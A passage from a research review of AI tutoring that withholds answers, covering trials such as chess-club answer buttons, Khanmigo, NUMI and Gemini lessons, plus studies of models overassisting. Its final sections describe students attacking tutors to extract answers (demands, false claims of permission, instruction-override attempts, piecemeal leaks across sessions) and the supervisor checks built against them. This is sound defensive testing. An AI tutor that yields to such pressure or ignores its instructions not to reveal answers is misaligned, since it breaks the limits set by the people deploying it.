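| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no assistant) | – | 77% | 7% |

The 11-point difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers does not establish that hints protect people or that answers harm them, because self-selection could account for all of it. The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant solved 89% of the test problems, against 77% in the control group, although both groups had practised without AI. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this gap (p is about 0.01). The most likely reason is that people who choose not to use an available source of answers are unusually able or determined. The resulting 12-point gap is as large as the one between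 people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

Liu and colleagues note that the groups had similar pretest scores. But people who never used the assistant also scored close to the control group on the pretest, solving about 78% of the problems compared with 76%, and they were later 12 points ahead. The pretest missed whatever caused that gap, so it could also have missed a difference between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers.

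The people who asked for hints also did no better than the control group. Whether hints helped or harmed them depends on how they would have done alone, which is unknown. Their score was 76%, so hints raised it by 6 points if they would have solved 70% alone, but lowered it by 6 points if they were a little keener than average and would have solved 82%.

Random assignment allows a rough estimate for everyone who used the assistant. The control group should contain about the same share of people who would have ignored it. If those people would have solved 89% of problems either way, the rest of the control group solved about 75%, compared with 68% among those who used the assistant. By this estimate, using it for hints or answers lowered people's solve rate by around 7 percentage points on average, but we can't separate the effect of hints from that of answers.

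Liu and colleagues leave open whether a Socratic assistant would avoid the loss of persistence, but elsewhere in the paper they call interventions such as Socratic AI "band-aids" because people would still be tempted to hand over their work.

### Hints by default, answers on request

An assistant can also give guidance by default and the solution only when someone explicitly asks for it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tested this kind of assistant in an experiment with 704 UK adults, modelled on Liu and colleagues' work. Participants practised on ten fraction problems, saw the correct solution after each, and then did six new ones alone. Those who had practised without AI averaged 65% on the six new problems and those who had used the assistant averaged 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

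Only 39% of the people with this assistant ever asked it for a complete answer. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask discouraged people from handing over the problem, and that this may be why they found no clear loss. But people had to ask GPT-5 for answers too. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, Maier and colleagues told participants before practice that the test would measure what they could do alone, which gave them a good reason not to copy.

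The results may not conflict. The interval for the 3-point difference runs from about 11 points worse to 5 points better, so it includes the 6-point loss in the repeated fraction experiment. Everyone with AI had the same assistant, so the experiment did not compare an assistant that gives hints by default with one that gives answers by default.

Maier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in how the study responded to their use of the assistant. After each practice problem, one group read a short message describing how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their own understanding. A second group earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no monetary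 value. A third group received both the messages and the points, and a fourth had only the assistant.

The messages reduced requests for complete answers from 18% of practice problems to 13%, and people who received them did better on the test (67%, compared with 62% for people who had only the assistant). The messages worked mainly by making people less likely to request complete answers on consecutive problems. After asking for one complete answer, people without the messages asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with them.

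The statistical evidence for the messages is borderline. Maier and colleagues reported one-sided p-values of 0.026 for requests and 0.030 for test scores; two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.06. People who got the messages also did no better than people who practised without AI, so at best the messages prevented a loss.

The points did not clearly reduce requests for answers, and people who earned them averaged only 58% on the test. The points did make people use the assistant less in general. Asking for guidance carried no penalty under this scheme, but people seem to have asked for less guidance too (p = 0.06). A system that penalises answers may therefore also discourage people from asking for hints.

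### A button in the chess clubs

In the longest experiment on reliance, students in chess clubs improved by 30% with on-demand help and by 64% without it. Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani ran the experiment for 12 weeks on a training app. According to Glessmer's summary of their paper, there were 216 students, all with at least a year of training and about half of them 18 or younger. Students could earn bonuses of up to $150.

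According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Poulidis's page about the app, both groups got automatic alerts at critical positions. Like attention signals, these alerts did not name the best move. After students moved, the app either confirmed that they had found it or showed and explained the one they had missed. The only difference was that one group also had a button they could press before moving to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation.

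The experiment therefore tested what happens when students who already get hints can also get answers on demand, not how hints compare with answers. Students without the answer button still saw the solution, but only after an attempt, much as Kapur's students did with standard deviation. This is good evidence for delaying answers, but it doesn't show how well the alerts would have worked without the explanations that followed.

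Students used the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last, according to Poulidis's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* in INSEAD Knowledge. By then, they were asking for the best move every three or four moves, Knowledge at Wharton reports. They did better in training games at first, but the group without the button eventually caught up.

The students with the button also knew that using it would not make them better players. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." When asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of this group picked no tips at all, more than chose any other option. This makes it doubtful that messages like those in the fraction experiment would be enough over several months, although a reminder straight after each request may be more effective than knowing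 in general that answers are bad for learning.

Strong players over-relied on the button too. More motivated students, those who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study, lost less, but even the most motivated learned less with the button than without it. The losses came mainly from requests in positions that were difficult for the student but within reach. Requests in very easy or very hard positions made little difference. This pattern fits the idea of productive struggle, but it is a correlation because students chose when to press the button.

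The students with the button also played 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made the training less rewarding. This is the best randomised evidence that access to answers makes people practise less, and it covers months instead of minutes. Playing fewer games may explain part of the learning gap. If improvement were proportional to games played, playing 24% fewer would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%. The remaining drop, from 49% to 30%, would then come from learning less per game.

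The difference persisted in a test weeks after training ended, a result few studies of AI help report. Students in both groups also improved more than club members who had not used the app, but those members were not randomly assigned and may have been less motivated.

### Making people think before they see advice

Relying on AI can also mean accepting wrong advice. Cognitive forcing functions, such as LeetCoach's questions to programmers, are meant to prevent this. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses to avoid hasty diagnoses.

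In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such features with 199 paid online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants had to click to see its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to make their own choice first, which they could then change. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

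When the AI named the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing function. That reduction is useful, but people with a forcing function still found the right ingredient in only 27% of these cases, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, the forcing function made no measurable difference to accuracy.

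The paper offers only limited evidence for the trade-off it is often cited for, that people like the most effective designs least. People found the forcing designs more complex, but did not trust them (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) or like them (3.62 against 3.78) significantly less. The trade-off is based on correlations, in which people who rated a design higher did worse when the AI was wrong. That could happen with any design, because people who trust an AI more tend to follow it more.

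Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing did more to help people choose the whole swap correctly if they enjoy effortful thinking than if they don't. But both groups improved by similar amounts (21 and 17 points) at spotting the high-carbohydrate ingredient.

An on-demand button reduced over-reliance here but increased it in the chess clubs. The results are compatible because the studies compared the button with different alternatives. People rely on advice less when they have to click for it than when it appears automatically, but more than when they can't get it until they have made their own attempt.

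Later tests of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, one on finding the shortest path through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. An AI suggested solutions with a full explanation, a partial one that left some of the reasoning for people to work out, or none. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewest with full explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

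In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested a method closer to Socratic questioning. They asked 214 people to judge an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Beforehand, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often and people who considered changes accepted them most often, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. People found the questions about changes more helpful, although those questions were less effective.

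The paper's adjusted analysis gives the opposite ranking for accuracy, with the assumptions group doing worst. It also reverses the ranking of the tasks, so that drafts with errors appear easier to judge than drafts without. The simplest explanation is that accuracy was coded backwards in that analysis. If so, the assumptions group was more accurate than the group given no questions (p = 0.002), but that result isn't reliable until someone checks the coding.

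None of these experiments measured what people could do afterwards without the AI, so it is unclear whether a forcing function that makes people reject more bad advice also teaches them something or only slows them down.

### Which claims rest on random assignment to hints?

| Finding | What researchers assigned at random | Does it test hints? |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish students asked for answers less often with GPT Tutor | Tutor with hints, or ordinary chatbot | Yes, but only while students had the tutor |
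| Chess students learned less and played less with a button for answers | Guidance with or without answers on demand | It tests adding answers to hints |
| People solved fewer problems alone after using GPT-5 | Assistant or no assistant | No |
| People accepted less wrong advice if they had to click, choose first or wait | How and when advice appeared | No, since everyone could see the answer |
| People who asked GPT-5 for hints solved more and skipped less than people who asked for answers | Nothing, as people chose | No |

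The Turkish result is weaker evidence about reliance than it looks. GPT Tutor refused to give full solutions, so students had little reason to keep asking for them. The result doesn't show whether they would have asked an ordinary chatbot for fewer answers the following week.

The two kinds of evidence are easy to mix up, as in *Beyond Access*. The paper reports that reasoning came before answers in all of the guided statistics students' chats, compared with 22% of the unrestricted students' chats. But the students appear to have been regrouped by how they behaved in the chats before these figures were calculated, which would account for some of the difference.

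Only one study seems to have looked at whether Socratic tutoring changes how people later use an ordinary language model. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement* (2026) compared a Socratic programming tutor with one that helped students write clearer prompts. The two groups prompted in similar ways while using the tutors. When they later worked with language models on their own, the Socratic group asked more questions aimed at understanding, and understood more. The participants were a small group of graduate student volunteers, and unmeasured differences in motivation could have affected the result.

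A larger trial may help. Abel et al. (2026), in *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, registered an experiment in August 2026 that offers optional AI-generated hints to four of its five groups. It is designed to distinguish AI use that supports people's independent performance from use that replaces it. Participants will again choose how many hints to read, so only comparisons between whole groups will be free of self-selection.

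## Do students use a tutor that will not give them the answer?

Most students rarely use such a tutor if they have to start the conversation themselves. In a two-year trial in Tennessee, the typical student messaged the tutor in about a sixth of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. A tutor reaches more students when it steps in after an error, or when a teacher builds lessons around it. Trials of those arrangements have found effects on learning from almost nothing to about 0.3 SD, but none isolates the effect of withholding answers.

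### Khanmigo in remedial maths

Khan Academy, a non-profit, offers online maths exercises and videos. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested the two together in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were below grade level in maths and already attended a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, while the others carried on as before.

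In 14 of the 18 schools, the other grades carried on using programs such as Waggle and IXL, which set maths exercises but have no conversational AI. No group had a chatbot that gives answers, so the trial cannot show whether students would have learned more or less from Khanmigo if it had given them answers.

The Khan Academy group gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the comparison group (interval roughly −0.01 to 0.13). The estimated gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

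These figures include many students who were no longer using the program, because students leave remedial maths when their scores improve. In the second year, students were in remedial sessions for about 60% of their time in the study. Dividing 0.08 by that share gives 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. The calculation assumes that students kept no benefit from Khan Academy after leaving, so 0.14 is too high if they kept some.

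Practice alone could explain the gain. Each hour on Khan Academy raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains of 0.005 SD per hour on average and 0.009 SD in the classrooms that used their time best. The new estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small contribution from the tutor. The scores also come from the same test that Khan Academy uses to choose each student's exercises. The researchers planned to give the state's maths test equal weight, but their August 2026 paper does not yet include those results.

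### What students typed

Records from the second year cover 563 students and about 100,000 exercise sessions, each lasting from the start of one exercise to the start of the next. Of these students, 96% tried the tutor at least once, but the median student sent it messages on about one practice day in three, and in 17% of sessions where they made a mistake. Clicking a suggested prompt, such as "Help me check my answer", counted as sending a message.

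| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal reply such as "idk", or request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The largest category is hard to interpret. Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that short answers may show minimal effort or may simply be what a Socratic tutor asks for. If Khanmigo asks for the side lengths of a rectangle, for example, "10, 6" is the reply a cooperative student should give. When students did message Khanmigo after a mistake, they typically sent three messages, so the main problem was that conversations rarely started.

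Students may not know what to ask. Angel Chung, who built an AI tutor for programming, told The Hechinger Report that students "usually don't know what they don't know." But most students didn't click a suggested prompt after most mistakes, even though the prompts spared them from having to think of a question. Philip Oreopoulos's simpler explanation is that few students are keen enough. He told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for an engaged student who wants a good tutor, but that most students don't use it that way.

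Withholding the answer may also put students off. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrased for privacy, a student demanded the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again. A hint would not have improved this student's mark, and others in the same position may have stopped asking.

The evidence from other studies is mixed. In the Turkish maths lessons, students sent more messages to the tutor that gave hints than to the ordinary chatbot. But in the chess clubs, students pressed the button for the best move more and more often. This suggests that people who seldom ask for guidance might ask for answers quite often, although chess students who train for months are very different from children in remedial maths. Giving some of the Tennessee students a version of Khanmigo that gives answers would have tested this.

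### Sal Khan's preferred number

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, argues that 0.14 SD is the figure that matters and that 0.06 and 0.08 understate the program's effect. He also notes, correctly, that most of the comparison group used rival software, so the trial measures what Khan Academy adds to the tools schools already have. This makes even a small gain more impressive.

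But Khan describes 0.14 as the result for students who stayed in the remedial program for the whole second year, whereas the researchers calculated it by scaling up the result for everyone. They avoided comparing only the students who stayed because a successful program would move its best students out, making the remaining ones look worse. Scaling adds no new evidence, so the 0.14 is as uncertain relative to its size as the 0.08.

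Khan accepts that students rarely used Khanmigo, and had already told Chalkbeat that it was a "non-event" for most of them. He blames this partly on an interface that left students to seek out the tutor. Khan Academy has since redesigned its classroom program to make Khanmigo part of the practice, and its partner districts are due to start using the new version this school year.

In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made a smaller change. The chat window began opening by itself shortly after the page loaded, though students still had to start the conversation. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable difference in how often students sent messages.

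### A tutor that steps in

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a tutor that doesn't wait for students to ask a question. Nearly 7,000 students in the same Tennessee district used the researchers' own maths program, NUMI, for one lesson in March 2026. About 6,300 of them took a four-question test without help a week later.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to have the AI tutor or not. Separately, they assigned half the students to the mastery rule, which required three correct answers in a row, and let the other half move on more freely. Each student practised one of two topics, also chosen at random, and the test covered both.

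Students without AI saw a worked solution as soon as they got a problem wrong. After their first mistake, students with AI got a walkthrough in which the tutor named the likely misunderstanding and asked questions about one step at a time. After later mistakes, the program alternated between worked solutions and walkthroughs. Students could skip a walkthrough. Before attempting a problem, they could press a button to get a two-option question about how to begin.

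This comes closer than the Khanmigo trial to comparing guidance with answers, since students without AI saw the full solution. But the AI group also saw solutions some of the time and got extra help before attempting problems, so the result cannot be attributed to withholding solutions.

Under the mastery rule, mistakes triggered an average of 2.3 walkthroughs per student in a single lesson, and 42% of students typed at least one substantive message about maths. After a mistake, students with AI got the next problem right about 40% of the time, compared with 32% for those without it. The students with AI also took nearly three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. The accuracy figures should be read with caution because the tutor affected who made mistakes, and the students who still made them may have differed between the two groups.

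### Both, or neither

The table shows how many questions students got right a week later on the topic they had practised.

| | No AI | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move on | 39% | 37% |
| Three correct in a row | 37% | 39% |

Oreopoulos and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, particularly the question matching the first of the two practice exercises. Students with AI got it right 40.2% of the time and students without AI 37.0%, a difference of about 0.07 SD (p = 0.065). This focus is reasonable because the tutor slowed students down and left them less time for the second exercise. The two groups did equally well on the corresponding question on the topic they had not practised, which suggests that the gain came from practice.

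The gain is still fragile. When the researchers used both exercises and subtracted each student's score on the unpractised topic, the AI group's advantage was 0.03 questions, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.09.

For a school choosing among all four versions, it also matters that students with both the tutor and the mastery rule did no better than students with neither, who saw worked solutions and could move on when they liked. The AI tutor looks helpful under the mastery rule partly because students who had the rule without AI scored slightly lower than those with neither. The rule had raised the share of students who got three in a row on the first exercise from 30% to 58%, so a streak in practice was a poor guide to what they would remember.

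The researchers also report a larger gain on harder topics (6 points, p = 0.017) and none on easier ones, which suggests the tutor may have helped most where students struggled. But students without AI got 44% of the test questions right on the "harder" topics and only 30% on the "easier" ones. The topics that were harder in practice did not have harder test questions, which weakens this explanation.

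Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints" of a benefit, but that he didn't want to claim AI had proved a game changer.

### Waiting or stepping in

A tutor that waits to be asked helps only students who realise they need help, want it and are willing to ask. A tutor that steps in after an error reaches everyone who makes one, as the Socratic tutor did with adults writing equations about fences, but this also interrupts people who would have corrected a careless slip themselves.

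The interruptions take up practice time. Under the mastery rule, students with NUMI's tutor completed about seven problems in the first exercise, compared with nearly ten for students without it. Doing fewer problems may be worthwhile if students learn from each mistake, but a lesson has a fixed length, and some students never reached the second exercise.

NUMI and Khanmigo ran in the same district, but they differed in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of offering help before students ask. NUMI was a one-off lesson for whole classes, with a script for teachers and a test afterwards. Khanmigo was part of the routine for two years, and only for students who were behind. Students might skip NUMI's walkthroughs too once the novelty wore off. Researchers could isolate the effect by giving students the same tutor for several months and randomly assigning whether it offers help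 after an error or only when asked.

### Write your own hint first

Another approach is to make people attempt the task before they get any help. Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, tried this with 97 students in an online graduate data science course. The students wrote hints for someone else's faulty code, so they had to find the mistakes and explain them without giving the whole correction.

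One group of students wrote hints on their own. A second group could click a button at any time to see a hint written by GPT-4. The third group wrote a hint first, then saw GPT-4's and revised their own. The third group therefore had to both attempt a hint and see GPT-4's, while the second could copy GPT-4's hint or never open it.

The group that wrote first produced the best hints. They also identified significantly more of the mistakes in the code than students working alone, while students with the button did not differ significantly from either group. But GPT-4 contributed to the revised hints, so their quality reflects its help as well as the students' work. Some of the errors and padding in GPT-4's hints also ended up in the students' versions.

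The three groups did not differ significantly on a test at the end of the course. The test had six questions and each group had about 32 students, so it could have missed a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. Writing first took more than twice as long as the other two methods in the first week, though not in the second.

All three groups in this experiment had a correct solution to the programming problem beside the faulty one from the start, so nothing was really withheld. The groups differed in whether and when they saw GPT-4's help, so the experiment tests the timing of help and provides little evidence on hints versus answers.

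### Pairs of students in Sierra Leone

Teachers can also organise the use of a tutor. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly assigned half of the maths classes in each school and grade to spend two of their four weekly lessons using Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot meant to guide students towards understanding.

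The teacher introduced the topic, and students then worked in pairs with Gemini, one typing and the other taking notes. The teacher had written the opening prompts, so students didn't have to think of a first question. A class discussion followed.

After about two months, these classes scored 0.258 SD higher than classes with ordinary lessons (interval 0.03 to 0.49). That is four times the yearly estimate from Tennessee, though the interval is wide and the comparison lessons were very different. The whole gain seems to have come from grade 8, where the estimate was about 0.35 SD, while the grade 7 estimate was slightly negative. Students who started with higher maths scores gained more.

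Google & Fab AI were surprised that 69% of students spent at least the requested 12 hours in Guided Learning lessons. But they measured this from attendance, so a student who watched a partner type counted as a user. The students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. If half came from students, each pair sent roughly nine per hour of lessons, including the time when the teacher was talking. A similar calculation for Tennessee gives about 14 messages to Khanmigo per hour of practice, although a few heavy users raise that average. The organised lessons brought nearly every student into a conversation with the tutor, but may not have led to more messages per hour.

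Gemini mostly withheld answers. Another Gemini model classified 76% of the tutor's messages as guiding questions and 2% as direct solutions. Weighted by length, the share of conversations in which students mainly wanted solutions fell from 25% in the first week to 1% in the second-to-last, then rose to 6% in the final week. Students may have learned to use the tutor as intended, or may have given up asking for solutions. Teachers may also have written better prompts.

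The trial can't show whether the questions caused the gain, because no class used Gemini in its ordinary mode. The Guided Learning classes also had tablets or computers, pair work and lessons built to a common plan, and the comparison classes had none of these as part of the trial. Many teachers taught both kinds of class, which makes it less likely that better teachers explain the result.

### Tutors that instructors designed themselves

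In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design the AI tools for their own courses. The trial covered 7,200 students in applied science, technology and maths classes. The researchers randomly assigned classes to introduce the tools immediately or a term later, then compared exam results with those from earlier years. Most of the exams were supervised and taken on paper.

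Exam scores rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers counted each student equally (interval 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 SD when they counted each class equally (0.02 to 0.51). These are large effects for a whole course. Students took the exams without AI, so the tools cannot have raised scores by supplying answers during the exams.

Many of the tools withheld answers at first. Nineteen classes had coaching assistants that used some form of Socratic questioning, and most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing the answer. But classes also had practice questions, simulated business meetings and assistants that helped students find course materials. The average class used AI for three teaching purposes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few classes to tell which tools worked, so withholding answers may have contributed little to the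 gain.

They attribute their success to letting instructors design the tools, whereas earlier studies imposed one chatbot on everyone. That is plausible but untested, since no class received a standard chatbot for comparison. Instructors who volunteer to build a tool for their students may also put more work into the rest of the course.

Students liked the tools, but few singled out the withholding of answers as a reason. When asked what they valued most, 49% of the students who commented mentioned practice and exam preparation, and only 2% mentioned support for critical thinking. One student in that 2% liked getting hints along the way instead of immediate answers to homework.

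Building the tools into a course did not ensure that everyone used them. About half of the 25 instructors who introduced AI described uneven use, or use that depended on the situation. In one class, "some people used it a lot, while the rest used it once."

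## Can language models give a hint without giving away the answer?

Language models can give hints without revealing the answer, but they don't do so reliably, even when instructed to. When left to decide how to help, many intervene early and reveal most of the solution. Checking their messages or training them differently reduces this, though researchers have tested both methods almost entirely on simulated students.

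A tutor has to decide whether to help, when to help, how much to reveal, and when to stop withholding the solution and explain it. GPT-4o didn't make the first two decisions in the word-puzzle experiment, because its lists appeared five seconds into every puzzle.

### Stepping in after 18% of the reasoning

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, studied these decisions with an "intervention game" in which one language model plays a student and another plays a teacher:

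1. The student works through a problem alone, writing out its reasoning and an answer.
2. The teacher, which has the correct solution, reads this reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece it either waits or steps in with a message, which it can do only once.
3. If the teacher steps in, the student discards the rest of its reasoning and continues from that point with the message.

The student was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that solved 43% of the problems without help. The four teachers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2. They played the game on 500 problems each in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers.

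Frequency is the share of problems on which a teacher stepped in. Timing is the share of the student's original reasoning the teacher had read before stepping in. Immediate helpfulness is the share of interventions that turned a wrong answer into a right one, minus the share that did the reverse.

On average, the teachers stepped in on 90% of problems after reading 18% of the reasoning. They corrected a wrong answer in 25.5% of interventions and changed a right answer to a wrong one in 5.4%, a net gain of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved anyway. Gemini 3 Flash stepped in far less often in mathematics, on only 37% of problems.

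GPT-5.2 usually stepped in after the first or second piece of reasoning, so the number of chances to interrupt can't explain its behaviour. That number would matter for a teacher who rarely stepped in at any one check. With 1,500 characters of reasoning there are about 30 checks, and a teacher with a 10% chance of stepping in at each one would do so on 96% of problems. Teo and colleagues tried other instructions in debugging, where telling GPT-5.2 to intervene only if truly necessary made almost no difference.

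In a second version, the teachers read the student's full reasoning and learned whether the answer was right before deciding whether to step in. They stepped in on 54% of problems, with a net gain of 30 points per intervention. Averaged over all problems, the gain was about 16 points, compared with 18 in the first version, but with 40% fewer interventions. However, a real tutor doesn't know in advance whether a student will succeed.

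Teo and colleagues also tested transfer by giving the student 300 new problems that needed the same skills. When the student could see the earlier problem and the teacher's help, its accuracy changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 in brain teasers, but none of these changes was reliable. They suggest that the teacher's messages were too specific to the original problem.

Another possibility is that this student gains little from any earlier example. Showing the student its own unaided attempt, marked right or wrong, made no reliable difference either, and the experiment did not include a lesson known to work. The student also "learned" only by using text it was shown. It could not get bored, lose confidence or remember anything the next day, so the experiment measures how models help but not what people learn from that help.

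### People with the same brain teasers

Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers, using the same student's reasoning. More than half had no teaching experience. The table compares the 25 who read the reasoning piece by piece with the four models on the same teasers.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| Average point in the reasoning | 74% | 24% |
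| Stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% |
| Messages revealing the full solution | 5% | 14% |
| Messages revealing nearly all of it | 30% | 45% |

In one teaser, the word BEETROOT changes letter by letter into YOURSELF, and the answer is "be true to yourself". After seeing 50 characters of the student's reasoning, GPT-5.2 suggested reading the first and last words aloud, then explained that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to" and that YOURSELF stays as it is. One person let the student finish, then suggested only that it say the phrase out loud. Both suggested the useful step of speaking the words, but GPT-5.2 also gave away the solution.

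The set-up may explain part of the gap in frequency. People pressed one key to read on and another to interrupt, while the models had to answer yes or no after every piece. GPT-5.2 sorted the messages by how much they revealed, so the last two rows depend on its classifications.

The other 25 people, who read all of the student's reasoning first, stepped in on 40% of the teasers the student had solved, sometimes to praise the reasoning and sometimes to point out a faulty step on the way to the right answer. The models never stepped in on these teasers when they had identified the answer as right. The comparison doesn't show which approach teaches more, but a tutor that looks only at the final answer will miss some bad reasoning.

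### Checking each message before the student sees it

Models told to withhold an answer also tend to reveal it when pressed. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) found that tutor models often gave answers to simulated students who kept asking for them.

Pisan's programming tutor puts a supervisor between the model and the student. It ranks help on an eight-step ladder: encouragement, restating the problem, pointing to a concept, a leading question about the next step, a description of the approach in words, a worked example of a different problem, code with the key lines left blank, and the full solution. Each message then goes through several stages:

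1. Ordinary code sets the highest step allowed, based on the student's record. It never reads the student's message, so pleading cannot raise the limit.
2. The tutor model drafts a reply within that limit.
3. A second piece of ordinary code removes anything that looks like a solution in code.
4. If the reply is risky, another language model compares it with the limit and can send it back for one rewrite. If the rewrite still contains solution code, the student gets a stock reply instead.

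Pisan tested the system with about two dozen scripted messages per run. Some came from an honest but stuck student, and others from characters who demanded the code, claimed that a teaching assistant had allowed it, or tried to override the model's instructions. Over several rounds of fixes, the share of replies within the limit rose from about 77% to 100%. The share of replies to honest requests for help that the supervisor sent back fell from 43% to zero. Excessive checking matters because frustrated students can open an ordinary chatbot instead.

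The remaining failures became subtler with each round. At first the tutor wrote fragments of the solution. Later it wrote no code but named the exact bug, telling the student they had used "less than or equal" where they needed "less than". The fix was to instruct the tutor to point to the area of the problem and ask one question about it.

A perfect score on 24 messages doesn't show that a tutor will reliably stay within the limit. A tutor that breaks the limit one time in ten would still pass all 24 about 8% of the time. Pisan also used the same scripts to fix the system and to test it.

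A student can also collect the answer in pieces by opening new sessions. *Leaks by Installments* (Muttineni, Narayan and David, 2026) proposes keeping a record of everything a tutor has revealed to each learner. Before sending a reply, the program works out which steps the learner could derive after reading it, and withholds the reply if those steps include the final answer or exceed a set limit. In tests of two small tutor models on 60 problems, this cut leakage through renumbered versions of a problem from 58% to 8% for one model and from 100% to 18% for the other. Honest simulated learners could still finish 98% of the problems.

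These two systems differ on what counts as a leak. Muttineni and colleagues treat a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers as a way to extract the answer. Pisan's ladder allows worked examples of different problems, and research suggests that beginners learn well from worked examples. A tutor that blocks every closely similar example may keep students from getting the homework answer but make it harder for them to learn the method.

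### Rewarding a simulated student's success

A supervisor corrects a model that is inclined to answer. Reinforcement learning tries to change the inclination, by scoring a model's behaviour and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, used it to train a small tutor model in mathematics:

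1. The tutor holds eight separate conversations about a problem with a student model, each up to 16 messages long.
2. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem eight times. The share it gets right is *r*_sol.
3. Judge models check whether the tutor leaked the solution and whether its style was helpful. If every check passes, *r*_ped is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Training makes the tutor more likely to behave as it did in the conversations that scored above the average for that problem.

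The main part of the score is:

reward = *r*_sol + (*r*_ped − 1) × λ

Here λ (lambda) is the penalty subtracted from a tutor's score for failing a check. Suppose one tutor states the solution and the student then gets all eight attempts right, while another gives hints that pass every check and the student gets four right. If λ is 0.25, telling scores 0.75 and hinting scores 0.5, so training favours telling. If λ is 0.75, telling scores 0.25 and hinting still scores 0.5, so training favours hinting.

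The table shows results on 500 new problems. The gain is how much more often the student solved a problem after the conversation than before it.

| Tutor | Gain (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
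| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Heavier penalties generally reduced both leakage and the student's gain, though not steadily. The tutor trained with λ at 1.0 leaked the answer in 18.4% of conversations, more than the one trained with λ at 0.75. All the tutors had instructions never to reveal the answer, but the untrained model and GPT-4o still did so in about a third of their conversations.

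The trade-off is partly due to the test's design. The student attempted the same problem it had just discussed, with the conversation still in front of it, so if the tutor had leaked the solution, the student only had to copy it. A higher gain therefore doesn't show that a tutor taught the student more, though LearnLM's low gain could mean that its hints were too weak, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest.

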